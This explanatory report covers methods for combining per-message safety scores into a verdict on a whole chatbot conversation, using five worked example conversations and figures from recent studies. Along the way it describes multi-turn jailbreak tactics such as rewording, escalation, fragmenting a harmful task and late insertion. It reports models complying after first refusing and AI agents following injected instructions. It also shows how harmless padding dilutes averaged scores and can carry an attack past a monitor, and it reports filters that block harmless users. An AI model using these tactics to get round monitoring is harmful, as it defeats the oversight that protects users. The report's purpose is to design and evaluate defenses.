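# How to combine evidence across messages when judging whether a conversation is safe

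## What a conversation-level safety judgment is, and how harm can be spread over turns

A conversation-level safety judgment is a decision about whether a whole exchange between a person and an AI chatbot is unsafe. Companies that run chatbots need to make this judgment because most of their responses to misuse or danger (ending the chat, limiting the account, bringing in a human reviewer, showing a crisis line) affect the whole conversation rather than one message. But the usual filter, as described in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), checks each prompt and its reply in isolation and lets the conversation continue as long as no single exchange breaks the rules. To judge the whole conversation, companies need a method of combining the results of those checks. A poor method lets harmful conversations through, stops harmless users, or does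 both.

### Scores, rules and error rates

A *turn* is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the assistant. Usage varies between papers. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, count a user's message and its reply as one turn, so their eight-turn sessions contain sixteen messages.

The *message score* is a number from 0 to 1 for how risky one message looks by itself. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) calculates it with software that compares each user message with lists of suspicious phrasings, adds up fixed weights for the lists that match, and caps the sum at 1. A *guard model*, which is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a safety policy, can also produce the score, but it takes more compute.

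An *aggregation rule* combines all the evidence so far into a single number, the *conversation score*, which is used to decide whether the conversation is unsafe. Some rules use only the message scores, for example by taking the highest. Others use the text itself. The system *flags* the conversation, meaning it judges the conversation unsafe, when the conversation score reaches a set value called the *threshold*. The term "flag" doesn't cover any action taken afterward.

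*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) uses y = 1 for a harmful conversation C and y = 0 for a safe one. The conversation score is p(C) = Pr(y = 1 | C), the estimated probability of harm given the turns of C, and the system flags the conversation when p(C) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Not every conversation score is a probability. Corll's is a sum of several quantities, capped at 1, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of harm.

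Two rates describe how well a rule works at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that are harmful. Test sets are almost no guide to it. Harmful conversations make up 41.7 percent of Hu and colleagues' test set (5,856 of 14,038) and 5.5 percent of Corll's (588 of 10,654). Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it, so they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10 percent and avoid measures that depend on the mix of harmful and safe conversations.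 Recall is calculated only from harmful conversations and the false-positive rate only from safe ones, so a change in the mix alone does not affect either. The share of flags that are correct does depend on the base rate, and changes steeply with it when harm is rare.

### Three meanings of "harmful"

If a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant refuses, whether the conversation counts as harmful depends on whether the label records the user's attempt or the assistant's compliance. Hu and colleagues note that some existing datasets mark a conversation as a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse) whenever malicious intent is present, while others do so only when the assistant produces the disallowed content.

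A detector that catches every failed attempt scores well on a dataset that marks attempts, but each of those catches counts as a false alarm on a dataset that marks compliance. Hu and colleagues' test set draws on 24 sources and keeps each source's own definition, so a single recall figure for it may mix detection of attempts with detection of compliance. For their training data they chose compliance, counting a conversation as a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. In line with common moderation practice, their detector does not receive the final assistant turn. When the harmful content first appears in that turn, the detector has to predict it from what the user has written.

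Pramod and colleagues also label by what the assistant does. Part of their benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an AI agent receives a malicious instruction through a tool result, such as an email, rather than from the user. The agent follows the instruction in 1,881 of these conversations, which count as harmful, and refuses it in 947, which count as harmless. Labeling by whether the user tried to cause harm would make no sense here, since the user is the victim.

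A conversation can also be unsafe in the sense that a person is at risk. Someone who writes about suicidal thoughts is not trying to misuse the assistant, and the assistant may answer perfectly, but the operator still wants to know. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tests a system for such conversations against human annotators. The system and the annotators almost always agreed on whether risk was present somewhere in the conversation. They agreed less often on the turn where it first appeared, which explains most of the system's lower recall when the test scores individual turns.

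The right label depends on how it will be used. An operator who wants to suspend abusive accounts needs to know about attempts, including failed ones. To measure how often a model does damage, the operator needs to count the times the model complied with a harmful request. A flag for a person at risk should lead to help, so the operator may accept many more false alarms than if the flag led to a ban.

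### Finished conversations and conversations in progress

An auditor reading last month's logs can see each complete conversation, but a live system has to decide at every turn using only the turns so far. In Hu and colleagues' notation, the live score at turn t is p_t = Pr(y = 1 | first t turns). The system flags the conversation at the first turn where p_t ≥ τ, and never flags it if no turn reaches that threshold.

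Judging a conversation while it is still in progress is harder than judging a finished one, and results on finished conversations do not automatically carry over. Hu and colleagues' detector uses later turns to interpret earlier ones, which is an advantage when the later turns exist. Their formulas include live scoring as an option, but their main results come from conversations that were already over.

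Per-turn scores also differ in how much context they take into account. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which examines chatbots in mental-health conversations, distinguishes local ratings, from a judge model that sees only one user message and the chatbot's reply, from ratings of the whole conversation. On average, the local ratings closely tracked the whole-conversation ratings, but they cannot reflect how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange, because the judge doesn't see it. Scoring each turn together with everything before it would fix this but would require many more long, expensive calls to the judge, and the study leaves it for later work. In the terms above, a local rating behaves like a message score, while a rating of everything so far is a conversation score updated at each turn.

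### Five example conversations

Five invented conversations show how aggregation rules differ. Each has eight user messages, and only these are scored, to keep the arithmetic short. In the three harmful conversations, the user seeks harmful help and the assistant gives it, so they count as harmful whether the label records attempts or compliance.

| Name | What happens | In truth | Message scores, turns 1 to 8 |
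|---|---|---|---|
| ORDINARY | Everyday questions | Harmless | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| LONE ALARM | A novelist asks one dark question for a plot | Harmless | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| LATE ALARM | A harmful request after seven innocent turns | Harmful | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| PERSISTENT | One request, reworded again and again | Harmful | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
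| FRAGMENTED | Innocent-looking pieces, harmful only when joined | Harmful | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The equal length is deliberate. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an older collection of multi-turn attacks, every attack conversation has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts turns can tell them apart perfectly.

ORDINARY and FRAGMENTED have the same eight message scores. Any rule that uses only those scores must therefore give both conversations the same score, so it will either miss the attack or flag the everyday user. This is the simplest case of what Mishra and colleagues formally define as a harmful session in which no single turn reaches the threshold for turns.

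LONE ALARM and LATE ALARM contain the same numbers in a different order, so a rule that ignores order cannot separate them. A rule that uses order can, but position may not deserve that much trust, since a novelist may put the dark question last. Research datasets also differ in how they label a conversation with one suspicious message. Corll includes 60 conversations with a single suspicious message among three or four innocent ones and labels them harmless, to check that isolated phrasing does not set off the system. Hu and colleagues include 903 conversations in which one adversarial turn sits late in an otherwise innocent exchange, and label them jailbreaks. Whether a tuned rule ignores a lone spike or acts on it would therefore depend on which dataset it was tuned on. LONE ALARM is what researchers call a *hard negative*, a harmless conversation that resembles a harmful one and is used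 to test for false alarms.

A live system also has to judge these examples using only the turns so far. Through turn 7, LATE ALARM is identical to ORDINARY, so no method can justify flagging it before turn 8 without flagging ORDINARY too. At turn 3 of LONE ALARM, the high score is the most recent one, and nothing yet shows that five calm turns will follow.

### The traces that spread-out attacks leave

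A *spread-out attack* is an attempt to get harmful help in which the evidence is spread over several turns. Researchers mostly sort these attacks by the attacker's tactics, but the pattern of scores across turns is more useful for choosing an aggregation rule.

When a user keeps making the same request in new words, each message gets a middling score, as in PERSISTENT. No single message is strong evidence of harm, but the number of such messages and their similarity to one another reveal the pattern. A program can measure that similarity by comparing the wording of consecutive messages. Similarity alone isn't enough without the middling scores, because people also rephrase harmless questions when a chatbot misunderstands them.

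When a conversation escalates, its scores rise gradually, for example by 0.1 per turn from 0.1 on the first turn to 0.8 on the eighth. Hu and colleagues distinguish conversations that begin harmful and become more specific (9,839 of the 48,339 jailbreaks in their training data) from those that begin on an innocent topic and drift over 6 to 34 turns (4,986). By the end, either kind may look like LATE ALARM under a rule based on single high scores. Only the gradual rise could give an earlier warning, but scores often rise in innocent conversations too, as when a chemistry student asks more advanced questions every week. For this reason, Hu and colleagues added harmless conversations with growing complexity to their data.

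When harm is fragmented across messages, the scores stay flat and low, as in FRAGMENTED. The scores contain no evidence of harm, and any evidence is in how the contents of the messages fit together. Fragmentation can also occur without technical instructions. Mishra and colleagues describe a privacy version, in which individually harmless facts about a person add up to a profile that identifies them.

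With late insertion, message scores stay flat and then spike, as in LATE ALARM. They may not spike, though, if the last message refers back to earlier turns and looks harmless without them. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark with 100 four-turn conversations, lists ten ways earlier turns can make a present request risky. In one, a pronoun or omission in a later message points to earlier risky content. In another, new information about consent, authority or health changes a judgment that was sound when the system made it. A message score cannot capture either because it covers only one message.

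Real attacks do not always fit one pattern. The largest group in Hu and colleagues' training data, 24,392 conversations or about half, consists of harmful requests presented in a respectable frame such as research or fiction. They write that each turn may look innocent alone, and only the overall direction reveals the intent. The scores for such conversations fall somewhere between FRAGMENTED and PERSISTENT. The group's size reflects what the researchers could collect or generate, not what attackers usually do.

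Some of the evidence is in the assistant's replies. In one of Mishra and colleagues' types, the assistant refuses at first and then gradually gives in. A system that scores only user messages, as in the five examples, would miss this.

### How much spreading helps an attacker

Developers already test single requests and longer conversations separately, and a model can do worse on one without doing worse on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Measuring the effect of the extra turns requires testing the same model on the same harmful goal, both in a single request and over a longer conversation.

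In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with GUI agents, models that operate a phone by reading its screen and tapping on it. They wrote 43 harmful cases and tested each with four stand-alone requests and two chains of four user turns that pursued the same goal step by step. They ran every test once with a plain system prompt and once with a guardrail, a short added instruction to refuse risky operations. A chain counted as a successful attack if the dialogue as a whole materially advanced the goal. An automated judge decided this, and two researchers checked all its verdicts.

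| Model | Single request, no guardrail | Four-turn chain, no guardrail | Single request, guardrail | Four-turn chain, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 79.1% | 37.2% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 62.8% | 14.5% | 34.9% |

With the guardrail on, moving from single requests to chains raised the attacker's success by 20 to 21 points on all three models. For Qwen, the guardrail seems to have been less effective against chains, since it cut the success of single requests by about 40 points but that of chains by only 21. For Claude and GPT, success also rose by about 20 points without the guardrail, so the guardrail kept roughly its full effect and the chains were more dangerous with or without it.

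Repeated attempts could also explain much of the rise, since a chain gives the attacker four chances instead of one. An and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the chain figure as cumulative exposure. If each of four tries had the same independent chance of success as a guarded single request, at least one would succeed 84 percent of the time against Qwen, 66 percent against Claude and 47 percent against GPT. The observed figures are all lower, at 58, 44 and 35 percent. The comparison is rough, because some cases are much easier than others, which lowers the benefit of trying again, and because the early turns of a chain may ask for less than a full request does. Still, these figures can be explained without assuming that accumulated context itself makes attacks more likely to succeed.

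This fits a finding, which Corll reports from a 2025 paper by Yang et al., that success in multi-turn jailbreaks looks much like success from repeating single-turn attacks. In that finding, the success rate after k tries follows the curve S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling A. Independent tries that each succeed with probability p give a curve of this form, because the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the same formula with A = B = 1 and c = −ln(1 − p). A ceiling below 1 would mean that some requests keep failing however many times the attacker tries.

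Corll infers that a defender should look for persistence before escalation. That seems right for attacks of this sort. If the fifth try works only because the attacker kept trying, the number of tries is the most important evidence, and a rule that ignores the first four misses it. The GUI-agent results add a reason to keep judging after a refusal, since another attempt at the same goal may succeed two turns later.

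The number of turns by itself explains little. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which tests whether models keep to custom rules of conduct, compares single requests, simple multi-turn conversations, and conversations run by an attack program that plans its moves. For GPT-4o, the rates of serious violation were 0.2, 0.1 and 25.1 percent. Five of the six models tested showed no increase from simple extra turns, while all six showed a very large increase from the planned attacks. The 25.1 percent figure is somewhat inflated because it counts an attack as successful if any of five strategies worked. But if the strategies were independent and equally successful, each would still work about 6 percent of the time, far above 0.2 percent. The length of a conversation is therefore poor evidence that it is unsafe. The way the user responds to refusals would be better evidence, and a system has to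 read the assistant's turns alongside the user's to see it.

The contrast is sharper when the single request has to state the whole harmful goal openly. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested 132 harmful goals on three models, both as single messages and as multi-step conversations with a simulated user. In the conversations, the harm score rose from 0 to 14 percent for GPT-5-mini, from 0.8 to 42 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 10 to 86 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A conversation gives the model more chances to err, the simulated user builds on the model's earlier replies, and no single message has to reveal the full purpose. The experiment shows how large the combined effect of these differences can be, but not how much each one contributes.

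*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of splitting up a task from the effect of repeated attempts, because it gave every kind of attack the same budget of twelve calls to the target model. Each attack tried to get correct answers to fifty dangerous biology questions. Against GPT-5, single-prompt attacks succeeded on 1 to 19 percent of the questions, an escalating conversation on 13 percent, and splitting the task into pieces on 45 to 51 percent. GPT-5 answered about 48 percent of the pieces but only about 1 percent of the original questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the success is luck. Splitting helps mainly against models that would otherwise refuse the request. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, it did slightly worse than the single-prompt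 attacks.

These fragments pose a different problem for the defender than repeated tries do. Brown and colleagues measured how well the guard model Llama Guard 3 could rank pieces of dangerous questions above pieces of acceptable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60, and 0.76 after special training on such pieces. Counting or adding scores that weak will not help a defender much. A larger model's ranking score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it read up to thirty of a user's most suspicious queries together, which supports the idea that the evidence lies in the combination. However, the pieces in this experiment were separate queries, not turns of one conversation. When an attacker works that way, each conversation looks like ORDINARY, and a defender can join the pieces only by tracking the user across conversations.

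## Flagging a conversation on any single message

The simplest aggregation rule scores a conversation by its highest message score so far. With message scores s₁ to sₙ and threshold τ, the system flags the conversation when max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ τ, so one message that scores τ or higher is enough, whatever the other messages contain.

The rule is easy to build and needs no tuning beyond the choice of threshold. It can flag a message as soon as it arrives, so the system can act before the assistant replies. Its flags are also easy to explain, because each one traces back to a particular message. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the documentation for the company's filtering service, shows a sample error for a blocked request. The error lists the score and threshold for each category of harm, so the developer can see that "sexual" scored 0.3 against a limit of 0.1.

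If a conversation's score is its highest message score, an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless messages. Corll's formula also counts repeated suspicious messages, but Corll similarly never sets the conversation's risk below the highest message score, because a highly suspicious turn should count in full.

With a threshold of 0.7, the rule gets two of the five example conversations right. It does not flag ORDINARY, and it flags LATE ALARM at turn 8, when the harmful request arrives. But it wrongly flags the novelist's conversation, LONE ALARM, at turn 3. It also misses PERSISTENT, which never scores above 0.5, and FRAGMENTED, which never scores above 0.1.

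### Checking only the newest message

Many chat filters check each new message and end the conversation if it fails, without calculating a score for the whole conversation. The result is the same as under the maximum rule, because a conversation gets past turn n only if all of its first n messages scored below the threshold. A developer who installs such a filter has therefore chosen an aggregation rule, perhaps without realizing it.

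This is true only if a failed check ends the conversation. If the filter blocks only the one message, the system has made no decision about the conversation, and the user can keep trying.

Drupal, a system for building websites, lets a site's owner choose which user messages its moderation filter checks. By default, the filter described in Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* checks only the latest user message, so an earlier flagged message doesn't block later ones. If the owner turns on "Scan all user messages", the filter checks every user message in the history and stops the request as soon as one fails. A single flagged message then blocks the conversation for as long as it stays in the history.

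In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, the developer abhisekmazumdar proposed an option of this kind for two other Drupal filters. In the proposal's example, a message that would normally fail is followed by a harmless one, and the filter checks only the second and passes it. In an ordinary chat, the filter would have caught the first message when it was the latest. The gap matters when a message enters the history unchecked, or when a blocked message stays there and the model reads it on the next turn.

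Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives developers access to language models, has the opposite default. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the filter examines every message in the request unless the developer marks specific content for checking, such as the most recent message. Rechecking the history costs money, and a message flagged earlier can block new questions. Strands Agents, a toolkit that works with Bedrock, avoids the second problem by overwriting the flagged user message in the history, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. To save money, it also offers an option to check only the latest user message.

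Anthropic's Fable models respond more mildly to most flags. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that one flagged request normally moves the rest of the conversation to a less capable model. The user can switch back, but the safeguards may trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. Similarly, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers who build on Claude to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue.

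### How false alarms grow with length

Every harmless message gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. Let p be the probability that it wrongly flags one harmless message. It passes that message with probability 1 − p, and if its errors are independent, it passes n harmless messages in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-positive rate for harmless conversations of n messages is therefore

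1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to n × p as long as that product is small.

| Error rate per message (p) | 10 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A filter that is wrong about one message in a thousand sounds excellent, but it would flag almost a tenth of harmless 100-message conversations.

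The top row is roughly what a very good filter can achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05 percent of queries would have been refused by mistake.

Companies sometimes report a rate per session instead, which readers can compare with a rate per message only if they know how long the sessions are. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. If all the triggers were mistakes, then under the formula a rate of 5 percent could come from an error rate of 0.1 percent per message in sessions of 50 messages, or 0.5 percent in sessions of 10.

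Chances for error often outnumber messages. Mistral AI lists eleven categories of harm, from violence to legal advice, each with its own threshold, and blocks a request if any of its guardrails is triggered. If a developer turned on all eleven and each had an independent error rate of 0.1 percent, a conversation of 50 messages would have 550 chances for a false alarm, and the false-positive rate would be 42 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for one category. A developer can also choose to block requests when the moderation service itself fails, so outages cause false alarms too.

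Scoring the assistant's replies adds more chances for a false flag, sometimes on replies that were appropriate. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation model may flag a refusal because it discusses harmful content. A cautious answer to an ambiguous question could therefore get a conversation flagged even if the question alone would not.

The same thing happens when a system judges one conversation several times and acts on any positive result. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI, used a language model to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm that the product's safety classifier had missed. The model judged each conversation four times, and at first a single positive result sent the conversation for review. Reviewers confirmed no missed cases among 318 conversations with only one or two positive results. The researchers later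 required three positive results out of four.

### Why the errors fall on certain users

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same conversation usually share a cause. For example, a user writing a crime novel with an assistant mentions violence on many turns, and a filter that misclassifies one of those turns as a threat is likely to misclassify others.

Filters do make errors of this kind. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model, examined the model's mistakes and found that it sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. Corll traced 121 false alarms among 10,066 harmless conversations to phrases from roleplay, discussions of what AI can do, and creative writing. These activities tend to fill a whole conversation. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable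 5 "What is protein?" led to a downgrade to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed that case, but a filter with such an error would repeatedly flag a biology student and almost never flag a history student.

A filter's errors can also depend on how people write. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51 percent of those that used it at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's false alarms became more common as threads got deeper. Yue and Vance did not find this bias in conversations with chatbots, so their study doesn't measure the errors of chatbot filters, but it is evidence that a filter's errors can depend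 on a conversation's structure.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) gives more general evidence that turns in a conversation depend on each other. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 67 relationships appeared statistically significant. Only 35 remained significant when it accounted for which turns came from the same conversation. The 202 conversations came from four users, so the exact share that would remain significant is uncertain.

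Clustering usually makes the false-positive rate lower than the formula predicts. Under the maximum rule, a second false alarm in the same conversation makes no difference, so errors concentrated in a few conversations raise the overall rate less than the same number spread across many. Suppose p averages 0.1 percent and every conversation has 100 messages. If all conversations are equally prone to error, the system flags 9.5 percent of them. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the conversations, where p is 1 percent, it flags 6.3 percent. If they all fall in one conversation in a hundred, where p is 10 percent, it flags only 1 percent, but that includes nearly every conversation in that group.

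A low average can therefore hide a product that hardly works for some people. For example, Anthropic recommends against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development because its safeguards cover a large fraction of the queries in those fields that could be used for both good and harm.

The formula usually overstates how many false alarms long conversations will produce. But it will understate the number if a developer measures p on opening messages and errors become more frequent later, as they did when Haiku read news threads.

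### Lowering the threshold or correcting for length

An obvious way to catch the attacks that the rule misses is to lower the threshold.

| Conversation | In truth | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORDINARY | Harmless | No flag | No flag | Flag at turn 1 |
| LONE ALARM | Harmless | Flag at turn 3 | Flag at turn 3 | Flag at turn 1 |
| LATE ALARM | Harmful | Flag at turn 8 | Flag at turn 8 | Flag at turn 1 |
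| PERSISTENT | Harmful | No flag | Flag at turn 1 | Flag at turn 1 |
| FRAGMENTED | Harmful | No flag | No flag | Flag at turn 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system catches PERSISTENT on the first turn, before the user has shown any persistence. It would also flag anyone who sends one message with a score of 0.5, and many harmless people do. Catching FRAGMENTED requires a threshold of 0.1, which flags everyone.

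The length formula shows how much lowering the threshold can increase false positives. Suppose that lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the error rate per message from 0.1 to 1 percent. In conversations of 50 messages, the false-positive rate then rises from 4.9 to 39.5 percent. To keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent, the error rate per message can be about 0.1 percent in conversations of 10 messages but only about 0.01 percent in conversations of 100. A threshold high enough to control false positives in long conversations would therefore be too high to catch attacks made of messages with middling scores.

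A system could instead raise the threshold as the conversation gets longer. But the rule would then no longer resist padding, because a user could send harmless messages until the threshold was high enough for a harmful one to pass.

The same weakness affects a correction in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers used classifiers to detect emotional cues such as loneliness, and usually counted a cue as present in a conversation if any message or exchange triggered the classifier. They noticed that this inflates the counts for long conversations. Their remedy is to choose a standard length K and ask how likely a random sample of K messages would be to contain at least one hit. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are hits, the corrected score is

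1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K), for N ≥ K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a single hit, this simplifies to K/N. If K is 4, LONE ALARM scores 0.5 instead of 1, which seems reasonable. But LATE ALARM gets the same 0.5, and a single harmful request in a conversation of 100 messages scores only 0.04.

When K equals N, the correction reduces to the maximum rule. When K is 1, it gives the share of messages that are hits, which is an average. Values in between produce fewer false alarms in long conversations than the maximum rule, but they are less resistant to padding. That weakness is acceptable in a study of how people use ChatGPT, where nobody pads a conversation to fool the researchers. The correction changed little in that study. The heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern stayed similar, and the main results use the uncorrected scores.

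### When one message should be enough

The case for the maximum rule is strongest when a message is extremely harmful and has no innocent reading, and the detector rarely makes mistakes. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier just for this material, which is separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models and screens every request that may contain such images. One image is serious enough that it should flag the conversation, however many innocent messages came before it.

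One objection to flagging on any single message is that context can excuse it. The novelist's dark question in LONE ALARM is an ordinary part of writing a novel, and a toxicologist may routinely ask about poisons. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision." That advice is right for most categories, and a rule that cannot take context into account will keep flagging harmless conversations like these.

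But the maximum rule is easier to defend for what the assistant produces than for what the user asks. How to judge a question often depends on why the person asked it, which context can explain. Working instructions for a weapon are usable whatever their purpose, even if they appear in a chapter of a novel.

Severity alone doesn't justify the rule. Biological weapons are among the most severe harms, so Anthropic gave its classifiers a "safety margin," which means they block some harmless requests near the boundary to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The severity of the harm may justify blocking those harmless requests, but questions about biology are rarely unambiguous, and a wide margin deliberately sacrifices precision.

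In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would have 85 percent fewer interventions. Under the maximum rule, cutting p by 85 percent, from 1 percent to 0.15 percent, would reduce the false-positive rate for 50-message conversations from 39.5 percent to about 7 percent.

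Precision also varies greatly between categories of the same detector. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) tested word lists that flag single user messages and used a language model to judge whether each flag was correct. The model judged 82.4 percent of flags for jailbreak attempts correct, but only 1.3 percent of flags for hate. If the harm were serious enough, an operator could reasonably flag a conversation on one message in a category as precise as jailbreak attempts, but nearly every flag for hate would be wrong.

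Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that the detector catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If each conversation has 50 messages, the detector wrongly flags about 0.05 percent of harmless conversations, and about 85 percent of all flagged conversations are harmless. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to human review, but not if it leads straight to a ban.

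An operator can let a single message flag a conversation in a few narrow categories of harm and combine evidence from several messages in the rest. This leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, because a single message can no longer flag a conversation in the ambiguous categories, where most of the errors occur.

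## Averaging the scores of all messages

Under the maximum rule, one message decides a conversation's score. Under averaging, every message contributes to it. The plain average of n message scores is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A *weighted average* lets some messages count for more than others. Each message gets a weight wᵢ, which can be zero but not negative, and the conversation score is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

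If all the weights are equal, this is the plain average. Corll examined weights that rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last.

### An average never exceeds the highest score

Let M be the highest message score in a conversation. Every score is at most M and no weight is negative, so wᵢsᵢ ≤ wᵢM for each message. Adding up these inequalities gives

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ M × (w₁ + … + wₙ),

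and dividing both sides by the total weight shows that the weighted average is at most M. The proof doesn't depend on where the weights come from. It covers weights that favor recent messages as well as weights that a model learns from data.

At the same threshold, an average flags only conversations that the maximum rule also flags. Switching from the maximum to an average can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch any new attacks unless the operator also lowers the threshold.

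Corll proves the special case in which every message has the same score s. The weighted average is then s × (w₁ + … + wₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) = s, however long the conversation is. If twenty messages each score 0.5, their average is 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 never flags them. Corll tried the rising weights on nine handwritten attacks. In five of them, every user message matched a list of suspicious phrasings, but the weighted averages were between 0.3 and 0.5.

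Corll then mistakenly describes the score of such an attack as "identical to a single suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation." An attack that scores 0.5 on every message has the same average as a conversation containing only one message, scored 0.5. Clean messages score 0 in Corll's system, so one message at 0.5 among nineteen clean ones gives a plain average of 0.025. With the rising weights, the result is between 0.017 and 0.033, depending on where the suspicious message falls, so the persistent attack scores at least fifteen times as high.

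Averaging separates persistent suspicion from a single odd message better than the maximum rule, which gives both conversations 0.5. Its weakness is that further evidence of the same strength adds nothing, so the score after twenty equally suspicious messages is the same as after the first.

The threshold of 0.7 also causes some of the failures. A threshold that suits single messages is usually too high for averages. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch the attacks that averaged 0.5, but not those that averaged 0.3.

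### The five examples

A live system recalculates the average after each message, so the table gives both the final average and the highest average reached during the conversation.

| Conversation | In truth | Highest message score | Average after turn 8 | Highest running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORDINARY | Harmless | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LONE ALARM | Harmless | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.33 (turn 3) |
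| LATE ALARM | Harmful | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 (turn 8) |
| PERSISTENT | Harmful | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 (from turn 1) |
| FRAGMENTED | Harmful | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.4, averaging flags PERSISTENT but not the novelist in LONE ALARM. The maximum rule can't do this at any threshold, because LONE ALARM has the higher peak. But averaging misses LATE ALARM, which has the same final average as LONE ALARM, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the novelist. Averaging still can't distinguish FRAGMENTED from ORDINARY.

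In live use, the running average depends on the order of messages. The novelist's dark question comes early and is averaged with only two other messages, so the running average reaches 0.33. The harmful request in LATE ALARM comes after seven innocent messages and raises the average only to 0.19. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag the harmless conversation and pass the harmful one.

After the first message, the average is just that message's score, so a threshold of 0.4 flags PERSISTENT at turn 1, along with anyone else who opens with a message scoring 0.4 or more. An operator could wait for a few messages before acting on the average, but would then let an openly harmful first request through.

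### Dilution by harmless messages

Suppose that one message scores h and the other n − 1 all score b. The plain average is

b + (h − b) / n.

One harmful message raises the average by an amount inversely proportional to the conversation's length. If the harmful message scores h = 0.8 and each harmless message scores b = 0.1, the average is 0.45 in a conversation of two messages, 0.19 in one of eight, and 0.107 in one of a hundred. Two harmless messages are enough to bring the average below a threshold of 0.4, so the harmful message goes undetected.

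If m of the n messages score h and the rest score b, the average is b + (h − b) × m/n, which depends only on the share of messages that score h. In this example, that share must be at least 43 percent for the average to reach 0.4. A conversation with ten openly harmful requests in a hundred messages would average 0.17, which is lower than the average for the novelist who asked one question in eight.

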